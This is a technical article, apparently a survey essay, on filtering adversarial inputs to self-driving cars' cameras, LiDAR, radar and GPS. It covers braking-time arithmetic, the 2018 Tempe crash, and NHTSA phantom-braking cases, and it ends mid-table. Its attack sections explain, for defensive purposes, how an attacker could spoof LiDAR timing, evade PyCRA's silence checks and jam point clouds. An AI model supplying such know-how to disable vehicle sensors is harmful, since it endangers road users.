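# Adversarial input filters for the sensors of self-driving vehicles in cities

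## What an input filter does in a vehicle that reacts to its sensors

An input filter checks the data from a self-driving vehicle's cameras, LiDAR, radar and positioning sensors before the vehicle acts on it, and passes the data on, repairs it or rejects it. Robots have used filters for decades to deal with noise and broken hardware. In city traffic, filters must also deal with adversarial inputs, a harder problem in which someone deliberately alters a sensor reading to cause a wrong action. An attacker can do this by changing the scene, such as by putting a sticker on a stop sign, or by interfering with the sensor, such as by pointing a laser at the one on a car's roof.

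### From sensor to brake

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, divides the driving loop into perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw data into objects with positions, such as a parked van, a cyclist or a red light. Planning works out where the vehicle is, predicts where other road users are going and picks a path. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the vehicle moves, the sensors' view changes and the loop runs again. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so one false object in perception can make the vehicle brake hard on an empty road.

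A camera produces a flat image, so the software has to infer distance. A neural network marks objects in the image with a box, a label and a confidence score. LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their echoes. One sweep produces a point cloud, the set of 3D points that the pulses hit. Radar sends out radio waves, sweeps their frequency, and mixes the outgoing signal with the returning one to measure range and speed. It works in fog and rain but gives a coarser picture than LiDAR.

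Two other sensors track the vehicle itself. A satellite positioning receiver, such as a GPS receiver, gives its absolute position. An inertial sensor measures its acceleration and rotation, which the vehicle uses to keep estimating its position when it loses the satellite signal. Most self-driving systems then combine data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene or of the vehicle's position. This is called sensor fusion. A frame is one complete sensor reading, such as one image or one LiDAR sweep.

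### How reactive is a car?

The word "reactive" comes from robotics. Ron Arkin defined a reactive robot as one that couples perception tightly to action "without the use of intervening abstract representations or time history". In *Behavior-Based Control*, Dellaert also gives a looser definition by Tucker Balch, which lets a robot keep a minimum of stored information. The looser definition is the useful one for cars, where a reactive system computes its next action from its latest readings in a short fixed cycle, with little memory or deliberation.

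Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, explains why someone would build a robot that reacts to its sensors. A stored picture of the world goes out of date, and a robot that acts on an outdated picture makes mistakes. The lowest layer of control should therefore finish each cycle within a short, fixed time and store as little as possible. This makes the robot depend entirely on its sensors. Gat gives the example of a robot with ultrasonic sensors whose pulse glances off an obstacle like light off a mirror. No echo returns, so the robot drives into an obstacle it could have avoided with a little memory of where the obstacle was. Gat made one important exception to the rule against memory, for filtering algorithms.

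Few if any cars fit Arkin's strict definition, but some of their functions are more reactive than others. Automatic emergency braking is near the reactive end because it brakes when something ahead is close and getting closer. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirms a rule that requires it, with pedestrian detection, on all new light vehicles in the United States. According to SAE Media's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System*, the deadline is September 2029 and most suppliers use at least two sensors, though Mobileye says a single front camera is enough. If Mobileye is right, some of those cars will brake without a second sensor to check the camera's images against.

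Lane keeping, which steers by the lane markings in view, is also near the reactive end of the scale. So are many end-to-end driving systems, in which one neural network maps sensor data directly to steering and speed. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) traces that idea back to a 1988 system and describes the industry as moving towards it. Systems with tracking and prediction are at the other end of the scale. Tracking links detections of an object from frame to frame into a path, and prediction extends that path into the future.

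A vehicle's position on this scale determines what happens after a bad frame. At 20 cycles a second, a car doing 50 km/h covers about 70 centimetres per cycle, so a single wrong frame rarely has much effect. A second wrong frame is more of a problem for a reactive system, which keeps nothing from earlier frames to check it against, as a tracking stack does. In *SoK*, a survey that traces sensor errors through to the car's movement, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) find that trackers and Kalman filters (algorithms that predict the next reading and blend the prediction with the measurement) absorb brief errors. An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian from such a stack has to keep up the attack over consecutive frames.

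Remembering earlier frames does not fully protect the vehicle, however. Tracking can also turn an intermittent false detection into a steady one, and prediction can put a phantom car detected at medium distance on a collision course right in front of the vehicle. Even detectors that use several frames can give most of the weight to the latest.

### The billboard of 2019

*Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) showed that a video billboard can be enough to steer a purely reactive network. The test took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car's network received a single current camera image, the current speed and a navigation command, and it set the steering and speed. A camera on the billboard estimated the approaching car's position, and the billboard changed its picture accordingly.

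In the first scenario, a car driving straight ahead swerved onto the wrong side of the road. When the team replayed the same images in heavy rain with other traffic, the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. In the second scenario, a single still picture was enough to make a car that should have turned right drive straight towards the billboard.

The experiment took place entirely in simulation, and the attackers had full access to the network. They reported worked examples but no success rate, so the experiment proves that the attack can work but doesn't measure how often. Most important for filters, the network followed the billboard even though its developers had trained it with injected noise so that it would recover from disturbances.

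More recent networks have the same problem. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the same simulator at 20 cycles a second. They blurred the camera images to imitate the effect of sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences.

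| Frames that the blur hit | Transfuser, driving score | Interfuser, driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th (about two a second) | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |

Both systems' performance collapsed under continuous blur, although the attack did not affect their other sensors. Interfuser performed better under sparse blur, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its built-in safety controller, but the same controller made it so cautious that it ran out of time even without an attack. The smaller differences are less reliable because all runs used one route of 1,130 metres, and Interfuser sometimes scored 100 under other attacks, better than it did with no attack.

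### The loop in three formulas

Write s for the true state of the road and the vehicle, and h for what a sensor makes of it. Then:

y = h(s) + noise + attack

z = g(y)

u = π(z)

Here y is the reading, g is the filter, z is the filtered reading, and π (the policy) is everything after the filter that turns data into the action u. In an end-to-end system π is the network, and in a conventional stack it covers perception, planning and control together. If the attacker changes the scene, for instance with a sticker, the attack term is the difference between the readings with and without the sticker. If the filter has memory, z depends on earlier readings as well as the current one.

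The vehicle only ever has y. It cannot look up the attack term, and g has to work from indirect signs. It can then do one of three things:

- pass the reading, so that z = y;
- repair it, so that z is an estimate of what the sensor would have reported without the attack, for example a smoothed image or a point cloud minus some impossible points;
- reject it, so that π receives no reading and the vehicle needs a fallback, such as relying on its other sensors or coming to a controlled stop.

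*Safety in Embodied AI (2026)*, a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, sorts sensor defences in nearly the same way, into detection and mitigation. It adds authentication, in which the receiver verifies that a signal comes from the genuine sender. Authentication suits satellite signals but has no obvious counterpart for pedestrians, who do not transmit a signature.

A filter can raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct reading, or miss an attack by letting an altered reading through. A stricter filter usually misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Repairing a reading that doesn't need it can also be dangerous, since a few odd LiDAR points that the filter deletes may have come from a child's legs.

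Sahu and colleagues built a detector that is a practical example of g. It compares two successive frames from three overlapping cameras and labels the newer frame as clean or as one of three attacks. It labelled all 4,450 test pairs correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. But it had trained on those same three attacks, and nobody tested it against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the filter and designs the attack to pass it.

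### Why noise is the wrong thing to practise on

Sensor readings go wrong because of faults, bad weather or deliberate attacks. A fault, such as a dead pixel row or a loose connector, is unrelated to what is happening on the road. Bad weather depends on the surroundings, but its effects are familiar, such as cameras working less well in poor light and LiDAR in fog. A deliberate attack differs from both because an attacker chooses it for its effect on π.

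Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the usual definition, which in the notation above reads:

π(y₀ + attack) ≠ π(y₀), with D(y₀ + attack, y₀) < ε

Here y₀ is the clean reading, D measures the altered reading's distance from it, and ε is a small limit on that distance. The altered reading must also remain a valid signal of its kind. The condition describes a very small change to the input that changes the output.

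Suppose a simplified controller computes its steering command as a weighted sum of pixel values, and all the weights have the same size w, some positive and some negative. The billboard network's image had 200 × 88 pixels in three colours, or N = 52,800 values. If every value shifts by ε, up or down at random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the command typically moves by about w·ε·√N. If each shift instead matches the sign of its weight, all the shifts move the command in the same direction, by a total of w·ε·N. This is √N times as far, or about 230 times.

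Both altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel. A filter that measures only the size of the disturbance gives them the same score, so any threshold that accepts ordinary noise of that size also accepts the designed image. Real networks are not weighted sums and a roadside poster does not cover every pixel, so the figure of 230 does not estimate any effect on the road. Such a filter would still be unable to distinguish a designed disturbance from ordinary noise of the same size.

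Zhang and colleagues describe false satellite signals whose position error starts tiny and grows, which helps them get past a Kalman filter. In camera tests by Sahu and colleagues, an analysis of what ordinary images look like partly separated blurred images from clean ones but did not separate the subtler attacks.

### The attacks a filter has to catch

An injection attack makes the sensor report an object that is not there. The attacker fires laser pulses that resemble genuine echoes at a LiDAR, or sends imitation radio signals to a radar. Zhang and colleagues consider phantom objects nearer than 5 metres still difficult to produce against modern LiDAR sensors and robust detectors. This is somewhat reassuring, because a near phantom directly triggers hard braking.

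A removal attack makes a real object vanish from the sensor's data. False pulses can mask the true LiDAR echoes, and a strong enough signal can drown out a radar. The attacker has to sustain the attack if the vehicle's software tracks objects over time, because the tracker tolerates an occasional missed detection.

An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern designed to cause errors in an image model, such as misreading a sign or overlooking a car. Its makers optimise it over many distances, angles and lighting conditions so that it keeps working as the vehicle approaches. The camera still works normally, so a hardware check finds no fault.

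Position spoofing feeds forged signals to the satellite receiver, so the vehicle computes a false location. Crude attacks first jam the receiver until it loses the real satellites, while subtler ones gradually overpower the genuine signals, leaving no interruption that a filter might detect.

### Filtering compared with robust training

Another defense, robust training, leaves the sensor readings unchanged and retrains the perception model on attacked examples until it gives the right answer despite the attack. In the formulas, robust training changes π, while filtering changes the input to π. The literature does not always separate the two. Zhang and colleagues put robust training in the same category as smoothing or clipping the data while the vehicle drives, but smoothing and clipping are filters by the definition used here.

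Retraining requires access to the model, whereas a filter can be added from outside, as Sahu and colleagues designed their detector to be. A filter that rejects a frame also raises an alarm, which the vehicle can use to slow down, while a retrained model returns an answer whether or not the frame has been tampered with, and raises no alarm. However, retraining doesn't add a step that can discard good data. The two approaches can be used together. The billboard example shows a risk particular to retraining, since training on one kind of disturbance did not carry over to another.

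### Where a filter can sit

The earliest place an input filter can act is inside the sensor. A LiDAR can vary the timing of its pulses or give them a fingerprint, and discard echoes that do not match. The next place is between the sensor and the perception model, where a filter can smooth an image or reject a whole frame.

Once perception has detected objects, a filter can run consistency checks, which test whether a reading agrees with physics, earlier frames or another sensor. A car that appears from nowhere fails such a check, as does a solid object with LiDAR points behind it where its shadow should be. At the fusion step and in the position estimate, the filter can compute a residual, the difference between a reading and its predicted value, and give less weight to a sensor whose residual is too large. Other vehicles can contribute their own view of the same street, if the radio link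 works and their data has not been falsified.

Some safety software checks the planned path or the control command instead of the sensor readings, so it is not an input filter. Zhang and colleagues find such software most effective against large or persistent deviations.

A filter that runs late in the processing has more to compare, but by then the error has passed through more of the software. An end-to-end network produces no intermediate list of objects, so checks that need one cannot run, and the filter has to use the raw frames.

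## What a wrong reading costs in city traffic

A filter that waits for more evidence usually makes fewer mistakes, but the car keeps moving while the filter waits. City streets leave little time for this because gaps between vehicles are short and parked vans hide people until they are a few steps from the car. Pedestrians and cyclists also have little protection in a collision, and another vehicle is often close behind.

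### The time budget

A car braking from a speed v at a steady deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and under hard braking of 7 m/s², that distance is 13.8 metres.

Suppose a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van at 1.4 metres a second and is 1.5 metres from the car's path. She will reach it in just over a second. If the car is 15 metres away when she comes into view, it will reach her at about the moment she steps in front of it. The car needs 13.8 of those 15 metres to brake, so it has less than a tenth of a second to sense, filter and decide.

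Now suppose a car would have stopped just short of an obstacle, and a filter adds a delay t. The car covers v·t at full speed before it starts to brake, and hits the obstacle at

impact speed = √(2·a·v·t)

The formula holds for delays t up to v/2a, which is about one second here. With a longer delay, the car hits the obstacle before the brakes come on.

| Added delay | Distance covered before braking | Impact speed |
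|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one frame at 20 a second) | 0.7 m | 11 km/h |
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 16 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 22 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 35 km/h |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 50 km/h |

Impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, so the first tenth of a second adds 16 km/h and the next adds only about 6. An impact at 16 km/h, though, carries about a tenth of the energy of one at 50. Driving slower helps less than one might expect. At 30 km/h the car can brake to a stop in only 5 metres, but a delay of 0.1 seconds still leads to an impact at 12 km/h, and a delay of 0.6 seconds uses up the whole braking distance.

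A filter's computation can add very little delay. Sahu and colleagues' detector takes 0.16 milliseconds, during which the car moves about 2 millimetres. Waiting for more frames takes far longer. A filter that passes an object only after it has appeared in three consecutive frames adds two frames of delay, or 0.1 seconds at 20 frames a second.

Hidden pedestrians also make the filter's decision harder. An object that appears suddenly is a typical sign of an injection attack, but it can also be a child running out from between two parked cars. The two can look the same in the first frame, and the filter has to act before the difference is clear.

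### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked its sensors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted to km/h.

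| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | LiDAR reported an unknown, static object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | The label switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | The label changed to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | She was partly in the car's path, and the software planned to steer around her |
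| 1.2 | 70 km/h | She was fully in its path, steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second wait began |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The wait ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator took the wheel |

When Uber's software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and calculated another path. Uber called this delay "action suppression". The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

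After the wait, a second rule let the software brake at Uber's maximum of 7 m/s² only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car slowed gently and sounded an alert, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

Going by the speeds in the NTSB's data, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second wait began. Braking at 7 m/s² from then would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. However, Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 km/h.

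The bigger failure came earlier, when the software discarded the record of the woman's movement each time it changed its label for her. As a result, it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. She was about 50 metres away when it first labelled her a bicycle. If the car had started braking then, by the same arithmetic it would have stopped several metres short of her, even with the slow build-up.

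The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, with Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. After the crash, Uber re-enabled them and changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changes. It also let the car brake as hard as the software's limit permits even when braking can no longer prevent a collision.

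Action suppression held back a brake command rather than sensor data, so it was not an input filter. However, an input filter would delay the brakes in the same way if it held back a detection until confirming it.

### Braking for nothing

Uber had reason to worry about false braking. If a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes hard for an object that does not exist, and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap between the two cars must be at least 13.9 metres to avoid a collision. With a gap of 10 metres, the car behind is moving about 25 km/h faster than the one in front when they collide.

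If the front car brakes at 7 m/s² for half a second, detects the error and holds its new speed, it loses about 13 km/h. The gap shrinks by only 3.5 metres by the time the second driver has matched that speed. A brief phantom is therefore much less dangerous than one that lasts until the car has stopped. Braking during the check can be safer than waiting for its result, as long as the check is fast.

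US regulators have investigated both mild and severe false braking. In February 2022 NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and no crashes. The total had risen to 1,182 complaint reports when NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" but added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

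*Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), an article on the consumer site CarComplaints.com, reports that the cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) at highway speed with nothing ahead. None left its lane or came to a complete stop. Drivers were using cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving at the time, and automatic emergency braking was not involved. Complaints rose after Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021, but also after it announced a recall for phantom braking that year, so publicity may explain part of the increase. Tesla changed its software in early 2022. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the investigation closed.

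Honda's cases look worse, and they do involve automatic emergency braking. Carrier Management (2024) reported that NHTSA had received 2,876 complaints in an investigation of about 3 million Hondas. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) counts 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may relate" to the fault. In a separate investigation of 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports, NHTSA listed three crashes and eight injuries, and described the fault as rapid deceleration that increases the risk of a collision.

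The difference between the two makers fits the arithmetic, since a car that slows moderately gives the driver behind more room to stop than one that brakes hard. But it is weak evidence, because complaint counts don't give a rate per kilometre, NHTSA had not established that the false braking caused the Honda crashes, and the Tesla findings describe highways, where gaps between cars are usually longer than on city streets.

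Failing to detect a pedestrian is usually far more dangerous than braking for a phantom object. The car can hit the pedestrian at full speed, whereas a driver who runs into the back of a car that has braked for a phantom usually has a seat belt and a crumple zone, though a cyclist or motorcyclist has neither. But phantoms have many more chances to occur, because a car can miss a pedestrian only when one is present, while a false object could appear in any of the 72,000 frames that a camera produces in an hour at 20 frames a second. A persistent phantom can also leave the car blocking a lane, with buses and ambulances stuck behind it. Pulling over is not always safe either. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along the road while pulling over.

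A filter's mistakes can cause either kind of harm. If it misses an injection attack, the car brakes for an object that isn't there. If it raises a false alarm and rejects a correct reading, the car can fail to detect a real person.

### Tesla's check on its own cameras

Some cars on the road already have a check close to an input filter. Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone and, despite its name, requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has spoiled the camera's view and warn the driver.

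NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a required step before it can demand a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) cites nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents that may be related, and nothing in the file suggests an attack.

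In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional similar crashes, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA says the data raise concerns about both the original and the updated version, but this is not a finding of a defect. Nine crashes among more than three million vehicles do not establish a failure rate, and the true number of crashes may be higher because limitations in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for them.

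The latest official step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July with a reply due by 12 August. No recall or closure has followed so far. The letter asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view and the software recognising it, and from recognition to the alert and to the handover. It also asks for the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms. An outsider would need these figures to judge any input filter, but Tesla has not had to publish them.

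Two of NHTSA's questions are about the risks of reducing false alarms. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also wants a list of every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, with any effect on the rate of missed detections. NHTSA is asking whether Tesla used a threshold to make the same trade-off that Uber made with a timer.

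An alert helps only if the driver responds in time. In an earlier investigation of crashes with Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA found that the hazard had been visible for at least two seconds in 93 percent of 109 cases, and for at least five seconds in more than half. Yet in 82 percent of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or did not brake at all. The sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out drivers who took over successfully. It still shows that a warning in the last second comes too late for many drivers, and by the braking arithmetic it would often be too late even for an attentive driver.

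### When a sensor error reaches the brakes

Most wrong readings never lead to crashes. Zhang and colleagues created a System Error Propagation Graph to show which ones can. Each node is an attack, an error in one part of the software, or a physical consequence such as hard braking. An error travels along a link between nodes only if it meets that link's conditions.

Three properties of the error do most of the work:

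- Precision is the attacker's control over the error. It is low if the error is random, medium if the attacker can aim it but with considerable uncertainty, and high if the control is reliable.
- Continuity is how steadily the error lasts. It is low if the error affects a single frame, medium if it affects several frames with gaps, and high if it appears in every frame.
- Distance is how far from the vehicle the false or missing object is. A close error demands an immediate response, one at medium distance will matter soon, and a far one has no direct influence.

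The main example is a phantom lead vehicle. An injection attack makes a car's LiDAR detect a car ahead that isn't there, and the graph shows two ways this could cause hard braking.

The direct route is to make a phantom appear right in front of the car. The rules allow hard braking only for errors at close distance, so this phantom can trigger it, but phantoms that close are hard to produce.

The indirect route starts with a moving phantom at medium distance. If the attack works in fewer than 90 percent of frames, the phantom's continuity counts as medium. That is enough to get it into the tracker, which fills the gaps and raises the continuity to high. The prediction step, which requires a moving object with high continuity, then extends the phantom's path until it conflicts with the car's own. This changes the distance from medium to close, and the planner brakes hard. On either route,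 the false LiDAR detection also has to outweigh the camera's evidence when the car combines the two.

Suppose a filter catches one false frame in five. The attack still works in 80 percent of frames. Its continuity is still medium, so the tracker fills the gaps and the car brakes. To stop the phantom, the filter has to remove enough frames that no track forms, or reject the track itself.

Nobody aims glare, but it can spoil every frame for several seconds, leaving a tracker no good frames to bridge the gap. A filter that looks only for signs of a designed attack would let it through.

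The graph is based on expert judgment and gives no probabilities. Two experts drew each attack's graph by hand, then settled their differences, and 15 other specialists commented on the results. The graph also assumes a conventional stack, so it does not cover end-to-end networks like the one that followed the billboard.

Real objects have to pass through the same tracking and prediction steps before the car brakes for them. In Tempe, the sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds, but the software kept erasing her track, so the prediction step never had enough history to show her walking into the car's path. A filter that breaks up tracks too readily would keep the car from braking for pedestrians as well as phantoms.

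## Checks made inside the sensor

LiDAR and radar are active sensors, meaning that they transmit a signal of their own. Before reporting an object, an active sensor can check whether an echo is its own by comparing it with the timing and content of the signal it transmitted. A camera cannot run this check because it only receives light.

Computers often identify each other by challenge and response. One sends a random number, and the other proves its identity by answering with a value that only the holder of a secret key could compute. A sensor can't identify a parked van this way, because the van can't compute an answer. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) adds that an active sensor cannot know the correct echo in advance, and that an attacker receives the outgoing signal just as the van does.

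### Listening while silent

PyCRA, a scheme from 2015, gets around this by using silence as the challenge:

1. At random moments, the sensor switches off its transmitter for a short time.
2. The receiver keeps measuring.
3. If nobody is attacking, the signal drops to the background level, because there is nothing to reflect.
4. If the signal stays high, someone else is transmitting, and the sensor raises an alarm.

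Suppose a LiDAR skips 1 percent of its pulses at random, and an attacker who cannot tell which ones injects a phantom car made of 100 points. The chance that at least one false point falls on a skipped pulse is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, in one sweep and over 99 percent in five sweeps, which take half a second at ten sweeps a second. A point there proves that a foreign signal is present but doesn't identify the other 99 false points, so the scheme can reject a frame but cannot repair it. Longer or more frequent silences would catch the attacker sooner, but the vehicle gets no measurements during them.

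The weak point is timing. Shin and colleagues found that an attacker can watch for the moment when the sensor goes quiet and stop transmitting too. If he stops before the sensor takes its next sample, the sensor measures the silence it expects. The attack therefore works whenever

attacker's reaction time < sensor's sampling interval

The team tested this on the infrared drop counter of a medical infusion pump, using cheap hobby electronics. According to *Sampling Race*, the attacker's reaction time could be as short as 2.8 microseconds, while the PyCRA design sampled every 5 microseconds. An attacker who switches off within one sampling interval also evades PyCRA's stricter detector, which uses a statistical test of the signal. Faster sampling would catch this attacker, but faster electronics would let the attacker evade detection again.

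A LiDAR differs greatly from a drop counter because it times echoes to about a nanosecond. Light travels 840 metres in 2.8 microseconds, so the same electronics would be far too slow. But a LiDAR sends separate pulses, so an attacker can avoid transmitting during a silence by answering only the pulses he receives, although this limits where he can place the phantom.

### Random firing times and pulse fingerprints

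To put a phantom between himself and the car, an attacker must predict when the LiDAR will fire. Suppose he stands 20 metres from the car and wants a phantom at 10 metres. A real echo from 10 metres returns 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. The attacker's light also takes 67 nanoseconds to reach the car, so he has to fire at the same instant as the LiDAR. If he waits for the LiDAR's pulse to reach him, his false echo arrives too late and the phantom appears behind him.

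Older LiDARs fire at regular intervals, so an attacker can easily predict when the next pulse will come. Many newer ones vary the interval at random. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts a false point by 15 centimetres, so if the firing time varies over 200 nanoseconds, the false points scatter over 30 metres and no longer look like a car.

Pulse fingerprinting marks the pulse itself. For example, the LiDAR might send two pulses with a particular gap between them and discard any echo without that gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on different cars from interfering with each other, so the protection against attackers is largely a side benefit.

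*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes defenses proposed by a team that spoofed the Velodyne VLP-16, an early LiDAR, in 2017. They included firing pulses in random directions, randomizing the pulses' shape and narrowing the angle from which the receiver accepts light. None met all of the survey's criteria, which included quick detection. For years, most attack research used the VLP-16, which has neither random timing nor fingerprinting, so the success rates from that research are weak evidence of how well attacks work on newer sensors.

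In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan tested newer LiDARs. Takami Sato, a team member, says in Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* that injecting a chosen pattern, such as a fake car, works only on first-generation LiDARs, because random timing and fingerprinting stop it on newer ones. Zhang and colleagues list two further obstacles to injection: an attacker can insert points only from a narrow angle and can control only a small number of them.

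Random timing did not protect against the team's removal attack. With a custom laser and lens, they hid five real cars from a newer LiDAR. The method, high-frequency removal, fires pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so the attacker doesn't need to know when the LiDAR will fire. Fingerprinting stopped the attack in 2024, but by 2025 the team had built a system that aims at a moving vehicle and an adaptive version of the attack that also works against sensors with fingerprinting. The adaptive version uses prior knowledge of the LiDAR's scan timing.

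### Random waveforms in radar

Engineers call each frequency sweep of a car radar a chirp. The difference between the outgoing frequency and the echo's gives the distance:

f = 2·R·S / c

Here f is the frequency difference, R the distance, S the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises, and c the speed of light. When S is 30 megahertz per microsecond, an object 50 metres away produces a steady difference of 10 megahertz, which the radar detects as a sharp peak.

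An attacker who sends a matching chirp with the right delay produces a peak as sharp as a real echo's. Waveform randomization changes the chirp's slope, S, or its starting time or frequency, from one chirp to the next. If the radar moves to 33 megahertz per microsecond while the attacker stays at 30, the difference between their frequencies drifts by 60 megahertz over a 20-microsecond chirp, which smears the false echo into a faint background instead of a peak.

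An attacker with fast enough equipment can record each chirp, including its random changes, and send it back. As with LiDAR, the phantom then appears farther from the radar than the attacker is. Randomization also doesn't prevent jamming, since the smeared signal still raises the background noise and can hide a weak echo, such as a pedestrian's. The arithmetic shows why a badly matched chirp fails, but it doesn't measure how well any radar on the road would withstand an attack.

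### Why a jammed point cloud cannot be repaired

High-frequency removal is a form of jamming. For each direction, a LiDAR records how the returning light varies over time, picks a peak (usually the strongest), and converts its arrival time into a distance. A jammer adds strong pulses to this recording. At ten million pulses a second, a recording of 800 nanoseconds contains about eight of them, 15 metres apart in apparent distance. The LiDAR picks one of these instead of the weaker true echo and reports a point at a more or less random distance.

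A filter that receives only the finished point cloud has very little usable information. Points on a solid surface usually have a neighbour within 5 centimetres, but Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, found that almost no points in a jammed cloud did. Two standard clean-up filters, which delete isolated points, removed some of the noise but brought back no objects. In the team's simulations, only about 3 percent of points in the jammed area were still within half a metre of their true position.

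The true echo still reaches the sensor. The LiDAR normally discards the recording, called the full waveform, once it has picked a peak, because storing and sending all that data would take too much capacity.

### Rebuilding the scene from the full waveform

Yoshida and colleagues built PULSAR-Net, a neural network that repairs a LiDAR's waveforms before the sensor detects the peaks in them. It processes a whole sweep at once, which has 32 rows of 1,800 horizontal directions and 800 time steps per direction, or about 46 million values.

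PULSAR-Net relies on the fact that modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once and record the echoes with several receivers. A jammer's beam is wider than the whole sensor by the time it arrives, so every receiver records the same false pulses at the same moments. True echoes differ from receiver to receiver because each laser hits a different spot. The network labels each moment in each waveform as background, true echo or attack. It then removes the attack and calculates the distance from the highest remaining peak.

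Jamming real traffic to collect training data would be impractical, so the team simulated waveforms and attacks from two public driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI. Each provided 1,000 scenes for training and 100 for testing. With at least four lasers firing together, the network put 83 to 87 percent of the nuScenes points and 89 to 90 percent of the KITTI points within half a metre of their true distance. A simpler method, which subtracts the average waveform of all the receivers, never exceeded 45 percent.

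Object detectors can fail even when most of the points have been recovered. When only one laser fired at a time, PULSAR-Net placed 68 percent of the nuScenes points correctly, but the detectors found almost nothing. Even with many lasers, the better detectors did much worse than on clean data. On nuScenes, PointPillars scored about 65 after repair, against 70 on clean data, but CenterPoint scored only 59 against 73. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false objects.

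The team then jammed a real LiDAR, developed with a large supplier, which fires 96 lasers at once and outputs full waveforms. They recorded 700 frames in four stationary scenes and three driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h, and hand-labelled 3,106 vehicles at distances of 3.4 to 59 metres. They had trained the network only on simulated attacks.

| Scenes and detector | No attack | Jammed | Jammed, after repair |
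|---|---|---|---|
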